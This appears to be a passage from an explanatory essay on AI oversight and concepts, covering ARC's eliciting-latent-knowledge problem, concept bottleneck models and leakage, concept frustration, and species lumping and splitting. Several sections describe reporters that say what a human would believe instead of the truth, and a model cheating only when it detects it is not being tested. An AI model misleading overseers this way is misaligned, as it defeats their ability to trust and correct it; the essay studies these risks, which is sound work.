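To predict that video accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know what happened, and hope it will also be right in cases they can't judge.

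Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. If people correctly label all the clips in a training set of 10,000, both reporters match every label, so their training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is identical. If people mislabel 50 clips because the video fooled them, the human simulator matches those labels too, and training will favour it over the direct translator.

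The difference can be stated exactly. Let $S$ be the set of histories that a person considers possible, $P$ the probabilities the person gives them, and $O(s)$ what the person would observe if history $s$ were true. The machine has its own $S'$, $P'$ and $O'$, but both have the same observation, $\omega$. The function $\text{Answer}$ takes a question $q$ and a set of probabilities over human histories, and returns an answer. The human simulator computes

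$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big)$$

and the direct translator computes

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big)$$

where $c$ translates machine histories into human ones. The human simulator uses the machine's model only to get the observation, and does the rest of its reasoning in the human model.

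Suppose the person thinks in terms of rigid objects, so the question "How many balls are in the bag?" always has a whole-number answer. The machine represents only small parts that can join and separate, so $c$ might group the parts that move together and count the groups. Before looking at the camera's picture, the person gives a probability of 0.98 to three balls and a working camera, 0.019 to an empty bag and a working camera, and 0.001 to an empty bag and a camera showing a false picture of three balls. The picture shows three balls, which rules out the second possibility, so the person is now 0.98/0.981, or 99.9%, sure that there are three balls. The machine's more detailed model gives a probability of 0.95 to histories in which someone tampered with the camera and emptied the bag. The direct translator therefore answers "none" with 95% confidence, while the human simulator answers "three".

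*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an especially simple kind of translation, a linear function that turns one model's representation into another's. A linear probe is a version of this for a single concept. But the set-up above doesn't require $c$ to be linear, or even short.

### Attempts to favour the direct translator

ARC tested possible solutions on paper. One side proposed a training method, and the other looked for any consistent scenario in which it would fail.

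Some proposals changed the training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other viewers, and then label what really happened. This would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that gives the best conclusion any person could draw. If the AI exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows, even that reporter will answer that the diamond is safe. AI assistants might teach people the missing facts, but explaining something may take far more resources than training a network to predict it. For example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might need far fewer resources to train than a system that could explain why they fold that way. People could also try to adopt the machine's model, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber".

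Other proposals penalised the way a bad reporter computes its answers. Since a theft happens before any evidence of it appears on camera, training could favour reporters that use only the early steps of the predictor's computation. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera so that nobody could notice a theft, and then decides whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe can be worked out before the thief decides, so a reporter that only predicts human belief would finish sooner than one that reports whether the diamond was stolen.

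The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depended more on the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a viewer would consider possible. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state without conveying anything the predictor represents about the diamond.

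### Whether a short translation might not exist

The hardest cases for ARC depend on the premise that $c$ can become longer than a complete model of human reasoning. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the machine. The direct translator needs $c$, which may grow as the machine's model becomes larger and less like ours. If $c$ becomes the longer of the two, a preference for simple reporters will favour the human simulator.

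Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that uses low-level physics and a person who asks how many people are in a room. Each additional layer between the two descriptions, such as molecules, atoms or fields, could make the translation longer. They concede that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They worry more about messy differences that people wouldn't recognise as higher-level or lower-level concepts. As evidence, they note that researchers in 2021 could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but couldn't recognise many others. However, an unexplained computation may still have a short explanation that nobody has found.

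The premise is therefore not established for AI models, but ARC wanted its methods to work even if it is true. ARC planned for this possibility because methods that depend on people being able to check an AI's work could fail soon after AI surpasses people in important areas, leaving little time to develop replacements. Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a solution for the worst case is possible.

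A language model trained on human text probably represents the human concept of a diamond somewhere, which should make translation easier. But the same training gives the model much of what it needs to simulate human beliefs, so it also becomes easier to build a reporter that says what a human would believe instead of what the model knows. Evidence that learners converge on similar categories would make a short translation more likely for ordinary objects, but training might still not find it.

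Christiano and colleagues describe two common replies from more optimistic people. Some expect the worst case never to occur, because training on easy questions will produce honest answers to hard ones, or because interpretability will reveal what a model represents. Others accept that the problem may arise for superintelligent systems, but expect to rely on weaker systems whose work people can divide into pieces small enough to check. Those systems could then help solve the problem for superintelligent ones.

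Experiments on current models give the first reply some support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find truth-related directions without using truth labels. It proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from weak to strong, and then asking it at deployment to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which identified hidden goals almost perfectly, also suggest that some translations are simple enough for a linear classifier to learn. However, the researchers knew the right answers in those tests. ARC's problem concerns cases where people can't supply reliable labels, and good results on the cases they can label don't show which reporter they have trained.

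Ghosh's experiments give a reason for caution, because the readings of truth probes shifted with the role when a model played a scholar from 1500. The probes behaved somewhat like a human simulator, tracking what a particular person would believe, though Ghosh had not set out to build one.

### ARC's change of direction

Later research by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mostly leaves open how to translate a machine's model into human terms. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) reported that ARC no longer pursued most of the approaches in its 2021 report and had turned to finding explanations of why a network behaves as it does. If the SmartVault's camera normally shows a diamond because there is one, an alarm could go off when a different mechanism produces the video, and the alarm system wouldn't need the concept "diamond".

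By 2025 ARC had chosen the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behavior from its structure, at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the problem of latent knowledge as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on existing models, which is one reason a more concrete goal might appeal.

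The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of the new approach. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Observing the catastrophe itself would take around $10^{18}$ samples. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be far more complicated, possibly as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would read them instead.

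This removes the need for a human vocabulary in the explanation, but the question still needs one because someone has to define a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's work. It says that a solution would have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, the same distinction that separates the two reporters. Work on detecting when a model gets a good result by the wrong mechanism was also on hold, because nobody had managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

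Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he bets that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first claim is very likely and the second is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete, and sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before such AI arrives. Neither figure is an estimate of whether a short translation exists, a question the research programme has moved away from without answering.

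### Questions with determinate answers

A translation can also fail because the question has no single right answer in the machine's terms. In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that it means "there is a rabbit" and tests the guess against later uses, as *Does Meaning Evolve?* recounts. But a rabbit is present whenever an attached rabbit part is, so the same evidence would fit if the word referred to rabbit parts. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that rival translations can fit all the evidence and no further fact makes one of them correct.

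*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares this linguist to engineers trying to work out what a machine's internal categories refer to. The comparison only partly fits the diamond case, because whether the diamond is in the room is a matter of fact. When the two reporters disagree about a successful theft, the human simulator is wrong, even though the training data don't separate it from the other reporter.

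The bag of balls can produce a deeper kind of uncertainty if the balls are made of clay and someone presses two of them halfway together. The machine may then represent every part correctly without settling whether the bag holds two balls or three. One translation might count a group as a single ball when a tenth of its surface is joined, and another when half of it is. Both fit the facts about the clay, and people who think in rigid objects never had to choose between them.

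For a given machine state $s'$, a question $q$ is determinate if all acceptable translations, $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on, give it the same answer:

$$\text{Answer}(q, c_1(s')) = \text{Answer}(q, c_2(s')) = \dots$$

The question "Are you at the right end?" passes this test in all five cells of de Blanc's corridor, but "Are you in the second cell?" fails in the middle one. Wentworth and Lorell connect their theorem to the same problem, since models that make identical predictions can have completely different internal structures.

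Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to clear cases. They ask about concrete things whose observable effects people understand, and require the right and wrong answers to be very different. They also look for a feature of the machine's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and helps the machine perform well. These requirements suit questions such as whether a diamond is missing, but overseers also ask about deception and fear, where unclear cases are common.

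Talking to the model may not resolve those cases. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues from Quine's work that conversing doesn't show that two speakers share concepts, and that mutual understanding depends on a shared conceptual structure. A human simulator could use the word "deceptive" as people do in every situation that humans can judge.

An overseer can give some questions a more definite answer by narrowing them. "Did the model state something it represents as false?" can be translated into the model's terms in fewer ways than "Did the model deceive the user?", although it leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Fear is harder to narrow. In people it usually combines a feeling, a bodily reaction and a tendency to avoid danger. If a model has only something like the tendency to avoid danger, whether it is "afraid" depends on which of the three are necessary for fear, and the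 overseer has to decide that before the question can be answered with a probe.

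## What happens when the list of concepts leaves something out

An overseer who narrows a question to get a clearer answer also leaves something out. How much this matters depends on how much the remaining concepts reveal about the outcome the overseer cares about. Researchers have studied this most closely in concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a list of human-chosen concepts and then compute an answer from those predictions alone. Language models have no such bottleneck, but the design is useful for studying omissions because, in principle, any information that affects the answer has to pass through the list.

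### Forcing a model to answer from a list

The design took its modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020), which trained networks to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify birds. The first part of the x-ray network, $g$, turns an x-ray $x$ into scores for ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part, $f$, turns those scores into a grade. If the network mistakes a blemish on the film for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that score, and $f$ recomputes the grade.

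Training minimises errors in both the answer and the concepts:

$$\text{loss} = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

The first term measures the error in the answer $y$, the second adds up the errors in the concepts $c_j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. Koh and colleagues called this joint training. In a stricter version, the two parts learn separately, and $f$ learns from the true concepts.

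On x-rays, the bottleneck networks were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 attributes such as wing colour, the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9% and the separately trained one 24.0%. Koh and colleagues pointed out that joint training lets the network change the concepts to improve its answers. This went too far when they gave the concepts very little weight on the x-ray task, and replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones then made the grades slightly worse.

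### Coverage as missing information

A list covers a task completely if, once someone knows the concepts, the original input has nothing more to reveal about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition, which draws on a 2020 paper by Yeh and colleagues, as

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

where $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is the information, in bits, that the input $X$ provides about the answer $Y$ beyond what the concepts $C$ already provide.

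Suppose the answer is "yes" when at least two of three independent conditions hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding. The list includes only two of them. If those two agree, they determine the answer. Half the time they disagree, and the answer then depends on the third condition, which leaves one full bit of uncertainty. On average, the list is therefore missing half a bit of the one bit needed to know the answer.

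A completeness score can express the same gap in terms of accuracy:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{A_C - A_0}{A_X - A_0}$$

Here $A_C$ is the best accuracy possible from the concepts, $A_X$ is the best possible from the full input, and $A_0$ is the accuracy of guessing. In the example these are 75%, 100% and 50%, so the score is 0.5. An overseer of a language model could similarly compare how well listed concepts predict some behaviour with how well the full activations predict it.

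### Information that leaks through the listed concepts

A bottleneck network may perform very well even when its list of concepts has a low completeness score, so its performance may not warn developers that a concept is missing. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained one on the two-out-of-three problem with the third condition missing from the list. The network reached an AUROC of 0.999, although the highest possible score using only the true values of the two listed conditions is 0.875.

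The model could pass on information about the missing condition because its concept scores are probabilities. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "yes", but the difference between them can encode other information. Each of the two listed scores predicted the missing condition with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the three conditions were unrelated in the data. Researchers call this leakage, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information that the predicted scores $\hat{c}$ carry about the answer beyond the true concepts $c$. In this example, nearly all of the missing half bit must have leaked.

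Training the two parts separately doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to predict from these scores whether a digit was odd or even. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. The second network should have been right 50% of the time but was right 69%, because the scores also reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts such models predicted did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

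Leakage is a problem for oversight because it can make a concept's label misleading even when the label is accurate. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, which measures how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the network encodes signs of spread in its grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases that information, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

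Checking whether the concept scores are right won't reveal this. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that both predicted the concepts with over 99% accuracy and the answer with about 99% accuracy. When they substituted the true concepts for the predicted ones, one network lost nothing, while the accuracy of the other fell about 30 percentage points below what the true concepts allow. To detect such differences they proposed a leakage score for each concept $i$:

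$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The leakage score measures how much more information the predicted concept carries about the answer than the true concept does, as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer, $H(y)$. Researchers still use this score, for example in *CBM-Bench* (2026), but a low value can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of network scored only 0.0017 because it predicted the answer directly from the image instead of leaking information through its concepts.

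### Whether leakage is always harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete and a network confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On a bird task with only 22 listed concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A network with 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concepts reached 73.3%. Its training included a penalty for wrong answers when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, which kept it responsive to corrections.

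The additional units did little harm to the network's predictions of the listed concepts. The two networks had AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. On average, about 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species were the same in both networks, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the strict network. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate network is better than an equally partial one from a much less accurate network.

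This argument is good for a doctor or birdwatcher who wants correct answers and the ability to correct mistakes. It is weaker for an overseer looking for unknown failures, because the 500 unlabelled units could contain what the overseer needs to know. For oversight, it may be better to keep the unlabelled units separate and treat the accuracy they add, about 26 percentage points here, as a measure of how much the list fails to explain.

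### When a missing concept makes known concepts conflict

A missing concept can also distort how the listed concepts seem to relate. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by two distances, one to the North Pole and one to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. A point on the equator is about 10,000 km from each. If the traveller could descend from there halfway to the Earth's centre, both distances, measured along a sphere at that depth, would shrink to about 5,000 km. The traveller can't explain this without the concept of depth.

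To find such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions of listed concepts with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which can represent properties that nobody listed. Two listed concepts, 1 and 2, and a latent $j$ form a frustrated triple if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}\, S_{2j})$$

where $Z_{12}$ is the similarity between the two listed concepts and $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ are their similarities to the latent. All three lie between −1 and 1. For the traveller, $Z_{12}$ is negative because the two distances oppose each other. Greater depth goes with a shorter distance to each pole, so $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ are both negative and their product is positive. The signs differ, and the triple is frustrated.

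Frustration, a term from the physics of magnets, is best understood as a hint that the relation between two listed concepts depends on something else. A frustrated triple is not a logical contradiction, since three quantities can all have correlations of −0.3 with one another.

The ordinary similarity between two directions treats every number in an activation as equally important, even those that don't affect the answer. Parisini and colleagues instead give more weight to the numbers that matter for the task:

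$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} F\, d_j}{\sqrt{q_i^{\top} F\, q_i}\,\sqrt{d_j^{\top} F\, d_j}}, \qquad F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\, g g^{\top}$$

Here $q_i$ is the direction of a listed concept and $d_j$ is the direction of a latent. The weights in $F$ come from a separate network that predicts the answer without a bottleneck. Its predicted probability of "yes" is $p$, and $g$ measures how sensitive its prediction is to each number in the activation. The average covers only cases where $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, since small changes matter most when the prediction is uncertain.

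The weighting can show a relation that ordinary similarity does not. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary similarity is 0. If the first number in each direction has a weight of 0.9 and the second has a weight of 0.1, the similarity of the two directions becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

For each pair of listed concepts, the frustration score is the largest value of $|S_{1j} S_{2j}|$ among the latents that frustrate the pair, or 0 if there are none. In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, the weighted score averaged 0.198 for a round Earth and 0.126 for a flat one, where depth has no effect on the two distances. The score with ordinary similarities did not distinguish the two. Because the weighted score was well above zero even for the flat Earth, a single score can't establish that a concept is missing.

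The simulation also matches the traveller's story only loosely. It draws depths evenly from the surface to the centre, and near the centre both distances are short. Across all depths, the two distances therefore have a slightly positive covariance, about 0.05 with the Earth's radius set to 1. Only among points at similar depths does one distance tend to fall as the other rises.

### How much accuracy an omission can cost

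Parisini and colleagues also derived the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the listed concepts alone. They assume that all concepts follow bell curves and that the answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of the listed concepts, the omitted concepts and some random noise is above zero. The best accuracy is then

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

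where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other four terms are easiest to see with one listed concept, which has weight $w_k$ and variance $b$, and one omitted concept, which has weight $w_u$ and covariance $c$ with the listed one:

- $T_1 = w_k^2\, b$ is the signal in the listed concept itself.
- $T_2 = w_k\, c\, w_u$ is positive if the omitted concept tends to push the answer in the same direction as the listed one, and negative if it tends to push the other way.
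- $T_3 = w_u^2\, c^2 / b$ is the part of the omitted signal that the listed concept can predict.
- $T_4 = w_u^2\, v$ is the part it can't predict, where $v$ is the variance of the omitted concept that remains once the listed one is known.

Suppose someone predicts whether a flat is expensive from its size, without knowing how central it is. Let both weights, $b$ and $v$ equal 1, with no noise:

| Covariance of size and centrality | $T_1$ | $2T_2$ | $T_3$ | $T_4$ | Best accuracy |
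|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 81% |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 65% |

If larger flats tend to be more central, size partly stands in for location, and leaving location out reduces accuracy less. If larger flats tend to be farther out, the two effects work against each other and size predicts price poorly. In the last two rows, the total variance of centrality is 1.25, because $v$ covers only the part that size doesn't predict. If the total were 1, the accuracies would be 83% and 67%.

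An omitted concept can thus do harm even when the list contains only one concept. This harm isn't frustration, which concerns the relation between listed concepts and so requires at least two.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

Parisini and colleagues tested these ideas on 600 synthetic datasets. Each had 50 concepts, and the list included between 10 and 40 of them. The omitted concepts were independent of the listed ones, consistent with the relations among them, or in conflict with those relations ("frustrating").

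| Omitted concepts | Accuracy with bottleneck | Accuracy without bottleneck | Frustration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.3% | 93.5% | 0.016 |
| Consistent | 71.8% | 93.6% | 0.028 |
| Frustrating | 69.9% | 93.6% | 0.037 |

Frustration reduced the accuracy of the bottleneck networks without making the task harder for unrestricted ones. However, the difference between frustrating and consistent omissions was small, and the formula doesn't explain the overall pattern. In these datasets $T_2$ was close to zero on average, while $T_3$ was large for both kinds of correlated omission and zero for independent ones. According to the formula, independent omissions should therefore have reduced accuracy the most, but they reduced it the least. The networks' errors in predicting the listed concepts were about 20 times larger with consistent omissions than with independent ones, and 30 times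 larger with frustrating ones. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from difficulty in learning the listed concepts. The formula doesn't include this difficulty because it assumes that the concepts' true values are available.

Two tests used real data. In the first, the task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines from their positive and negative sentiment, with sentiment intensity omitted. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but intensity rises with both. In the second, the task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern omitted. Adding the omitted concept reduced the frustration between the original two from 0.045 to 0.005 for headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for birds.

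Each result had a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, from ten rounds of training on overlapping data. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% and from 64% to 76%, but neither gain was statistically significant. More importantly, Parisini and colleagues already knew which concept was missing and had chosen it because it formed a frustrated triple. The tests suggest that adding such a concept can make the other concepts' representations more consistent. They don't show that an overseer could use a high score to work out which concept to add.

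### The right concepts in the wrong relations

A list can contain every concept a task needs and still misrepresent how the model relates them. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Abstraction Alignment* by comparing a model's uncertainty with a human hierarchy, in which oak and maple, for example, both come under "tree". They add up the model's probabilities for specific answers to get a probability for each broader category. If the model's uncertainty mostly disappears at the broader level, its mistakes fit the human hierarchy.

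Suppose an image classifier assigns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to three answers, which amounts to 1.37 bits of uncertainty. If all three are kinds of tree, the uncertainty falls to zero at the next level of the concept hierarchy, because their probabilities add up to 100% for "tree". If the answers are shark, whale and dolphin, in that order, it falls only to 0.97 bits, because the hierarchy puts sharks under fish and the other two under aquatic mammals. If the answers belong to three unrelated categories, it doesn't fall at all.

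Boggust and colleagues applied this method to a classifier with 100 categories and an accuracy of 67.7%. In nearly half of all cases, the model was confident of a single answer or a single broader category, but these cases accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. About half came from cases where it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. Most mistakes were therefore not near misses between concepts that the human hierarchy groups together.

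The hierarchy was sometimes a poor standard. It required every group to have exactly five members, which split vehicles into two arbitrary groups. Separating sharks from whales is biologically correct but hard to learn from images 32 pixels wide, and grouping them by appearance may be better for a task that depends only on appearance. Such a mismatch shows that the human and the model relate the concepts differently, but it doesn't show which of them should change.

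In another case study, Boggust and colleagues examined hospital records instead of a trained model. Four medical-coding experts compared the codes people had assigned to 3,372 clinical notes with the hierarchy of diseases and procedures in the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The experts were concerned to see so many codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions. One explained that coders are supposed to be as specific as possible, and the next edition allowed more specific codes. A catch-all category gives every case a place in the list, but it hides which distinctions are missing. A model trained on these records could also learn to overuse the catch-all codes.

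The method gives overseers little information when a model is confident and correct, because it uses the model's uncertainty to infer how the model relates concepts. It also requires an agreed hierarchy of concepts, which exists for diseases but not for forms of deception.

### Gaps that no measured task reveals

Measures of completeness and frustration both depend on a chosen task. For the lender's AI assistant, a list containing only "false statement" is complete for predicting wrong fees but not for predicting misleading replies. The gap shows up only after someone thinks of the second task. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that it is hard to identify in advance all the concepts that future tasks will need.

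This dependence remains even when AI systems draw up the list. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes and filters the concepts, and an image–text model scores each picture for them. This saves people from labelling, but the labels are only as reliable as the image–text model, and the list can contain only what a language model can put into words. Dropping the task weighting from the frustration score doesn't help either, because the version without it failed to detect frustration reliably.

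Rare behaviour is especially hard to cover. The information missing from a list, $I(Y; X \mid C)$, can't exceed the uncertainty about the answer, $H(Y)$. If a model cheats on none of 1,000 test tasks, $H(Y)$ is zero, so any list, even an empty one, counts as complete for predicting cheating in those tests. The model might still have a feature that makes it cheat only when it detects that it isn't being tested.

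## Lumping and splitting in biology and medicine

A list of concepts can cover everything that matters and still divide it too broadly or too finely. Taxonomists, the biologists who classify organisms, call people who merge cases into broad categories "lumpers" and people who divide them into narrow ones "splitters". According to NCSE's *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*, the English naturalist Edward Newman may have been the first to mention both together, in 1845, when he wrote that "hair-splitting" and "lumping" were giving way to truth. Ten years later, the botanist Hewett Watson told Charles Darwin that lumpers would count 60,000 or fewer species of vascular plants and splitters 300,000.

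Darwin found both lumpers and splitters useful. He was counting the varieties that botanists had marked within each species in plant catalogues, because he thought a variety was a species on a small scale. In a letter to J. D. Hooker of 1 August 1857, he wrote, "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers." The Darwin Correspondence Project notes that he also took their disagreement as evidence that species are hard to tell apart. If species separate gradually, some populations will be only partly separate at any given time, and experts can disagree about how to classify them without anyone being mistaken.

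### Giraffes under three definitions of a species

Biologists have proposed many definitions of a species. Three of the main kinds lead to different counts for giraffes:

| Definition | What makes a species | Result for giraffes |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | Members breed with one another in nature and seldom with outsiders | One or four, depending on how much mixing is acceptable |
| Phylogenetic | Members share a line of descent and a consistent inherited difference from other groups | Four to seven in DNA studies |
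| Similarity | Members resemble one another in body, coat or skull | Four groups by skull, eight or nine by coat |

The interbreeding test works best when two groups live in the same place. The biologist Jerry Coyne defends it as the right tool for explaining why animals in one area fall into distinct clumps. But most giraffe populations live apart, so nobody can observe whether they would interbreed if they met. In *A new paper confidently claims that there are four giraffe species* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), Coyne argued that ranking such populations as species is therefore subjective.

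Fennessy, Bidon and colleagues (2016) compared seven stretches of DNA from 105 giraffes and found four clusters, with no clearer picture when they allowed for five or more. In response, Bercovitch, Berry and colleagues, in *How many giraffe species exist?*, pointed to an earlier study that used 14 genetic markers from 381 giraffes and found at least six. They also objected to leaving out coat patterns and behaviour, which can affect how animals choose mates, and to discounting interbreeding between groups in captivity. Janke (2017), in *Response to "How many species of giraffe are there?"*, replied that the critics disputed the interpretation and not the data. This was largely true, so more data of the same kind could not end the argument. Petzold and Hassanin, in *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, noted that the DNA studies proposing four to seven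 species had not fully described their criteria.

Other kinds of evidence helped biologists decide how many giraffe species to recognise. Zimmer (2025) describes two studies from 2024. One found that giraffes belong to four main branches that have interbred little since they diverged about 280,000 years ago. The other measured 515 skulls and found differences between the same four groups, mainly in the hornlike growths on the head. Specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, then reviewed whether independent lines of evidence agreed. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* recognised four species in August 2025.

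Agreement between skulls and DNA is good evidence that the four giraffe groups are real. It doesn't show that they are species, since smaller groups may be real too. Bercovitch told Zimmer he would recognise eight species. Rasmus Heller, who led the DNA study, thought the evidence could support arguments for or against several species. Reticulated giraffes, one of the new species, get about half their ancestry from northern giraffes and half from southern ones.

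### More species without new discoveries

The number of species depends heavily on how biologists define a species. *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) collected cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms under a phylogenetic definition and another definition. The phylogenetic definition produced 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. If 100 species become 148 and the number of organisms stays the same, the average population per species falls by about a third. The 48% figure may be too high for organisms in general, because biologists are more likely to reclassify a group that already looks too broad.

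In 2004 Isaac, Mallet and Mace called this kind of increase taxonomic inflation. They argued that the number of known species was rising quickly mostly because taxonomists were raising known subspecies to species, not because they were finding new animals. According to the encyclopedia entry *Species concept of*, species counts based on the same data could easily differ tenfold. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* points out that a newly split species inevitably has a smaller range and population than the species it came from, so many more species qualify as threatened.

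Sangster (2009) tested whether a change of definition caused most of the increase in bird species by examining 747 proposals, made between 1950 and 2007, to change a bird's taxonomic rank. The increase had begun at least two decades before phylogenetic definitions of species appeared. New data supported about 85% of the newly recognised species, and 63% did not rest on phylogenetic criteria alone. Sangster concluded that the increase was progress and not inflation. His results count strongly against the change of definition as the main cause. They don't show that every split was worthwhile, because new data can reveal differences too small to matter for any purpose. Other taxonomists reply that lumping can do harm too, since a distinct but unnamed population may disappear before anyone protects it.

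### What splitting did for elephants and giraffes

Until 2021, IUCN treated African elephants as one species on its Red List and rated it vulnerable. It then assessed them as two species, rating the savanna elephant endangered after a decline of at least 60% over 50 years, and the forest elephant critically endangered after a decline of more than 86% over 31 years. The usual thresholds for these ratings are declines of 50% and 80%.

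Over any given period, the percentage decline of a whole population lies between those of its parts. If a rating depends only on the size of the decline, splitting a species can therefore worsen the rating for one part, but not for both. Both elephants were rated more endangered after the split, so much of the change must have come from newer counts and from the periods over which IUCN measured the declines. Splitting did show that forest elephants were in far more trouble than the other species. When ratings depend on absolute numbers, splitting can worsen both. If a species qualifies as threatened with fewer than 10,000 adults, dividing a stable population of 16,000 in half produces two threatened species.

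Classifying all giraffes as one species produced averages that hid differences between populations. Zimmer gives populations of 68,837 for southern giraffes and 7,037 for northern ones. If half of the northern giraffes died, the combined population of the two species would fall by less than 5%. *How new science is changing giraffe conservation*, by the campaign group IFAW, likewise says that healthy southern herds hid declines elsewhere under the old classification. But recognising four species did not by itself give any of them a new conservation rating, because each needed a separate assessment, as Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* explains.

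Conservationists also don't need a species name to protect a population. They had already moved dozens of northern giraffes within Uganda, where two populations have become five. US law can protect subspecies. The groups that petitioned the US government in 2017 asked it to consider subspecies or distinct populations in case the taxonomy changed.

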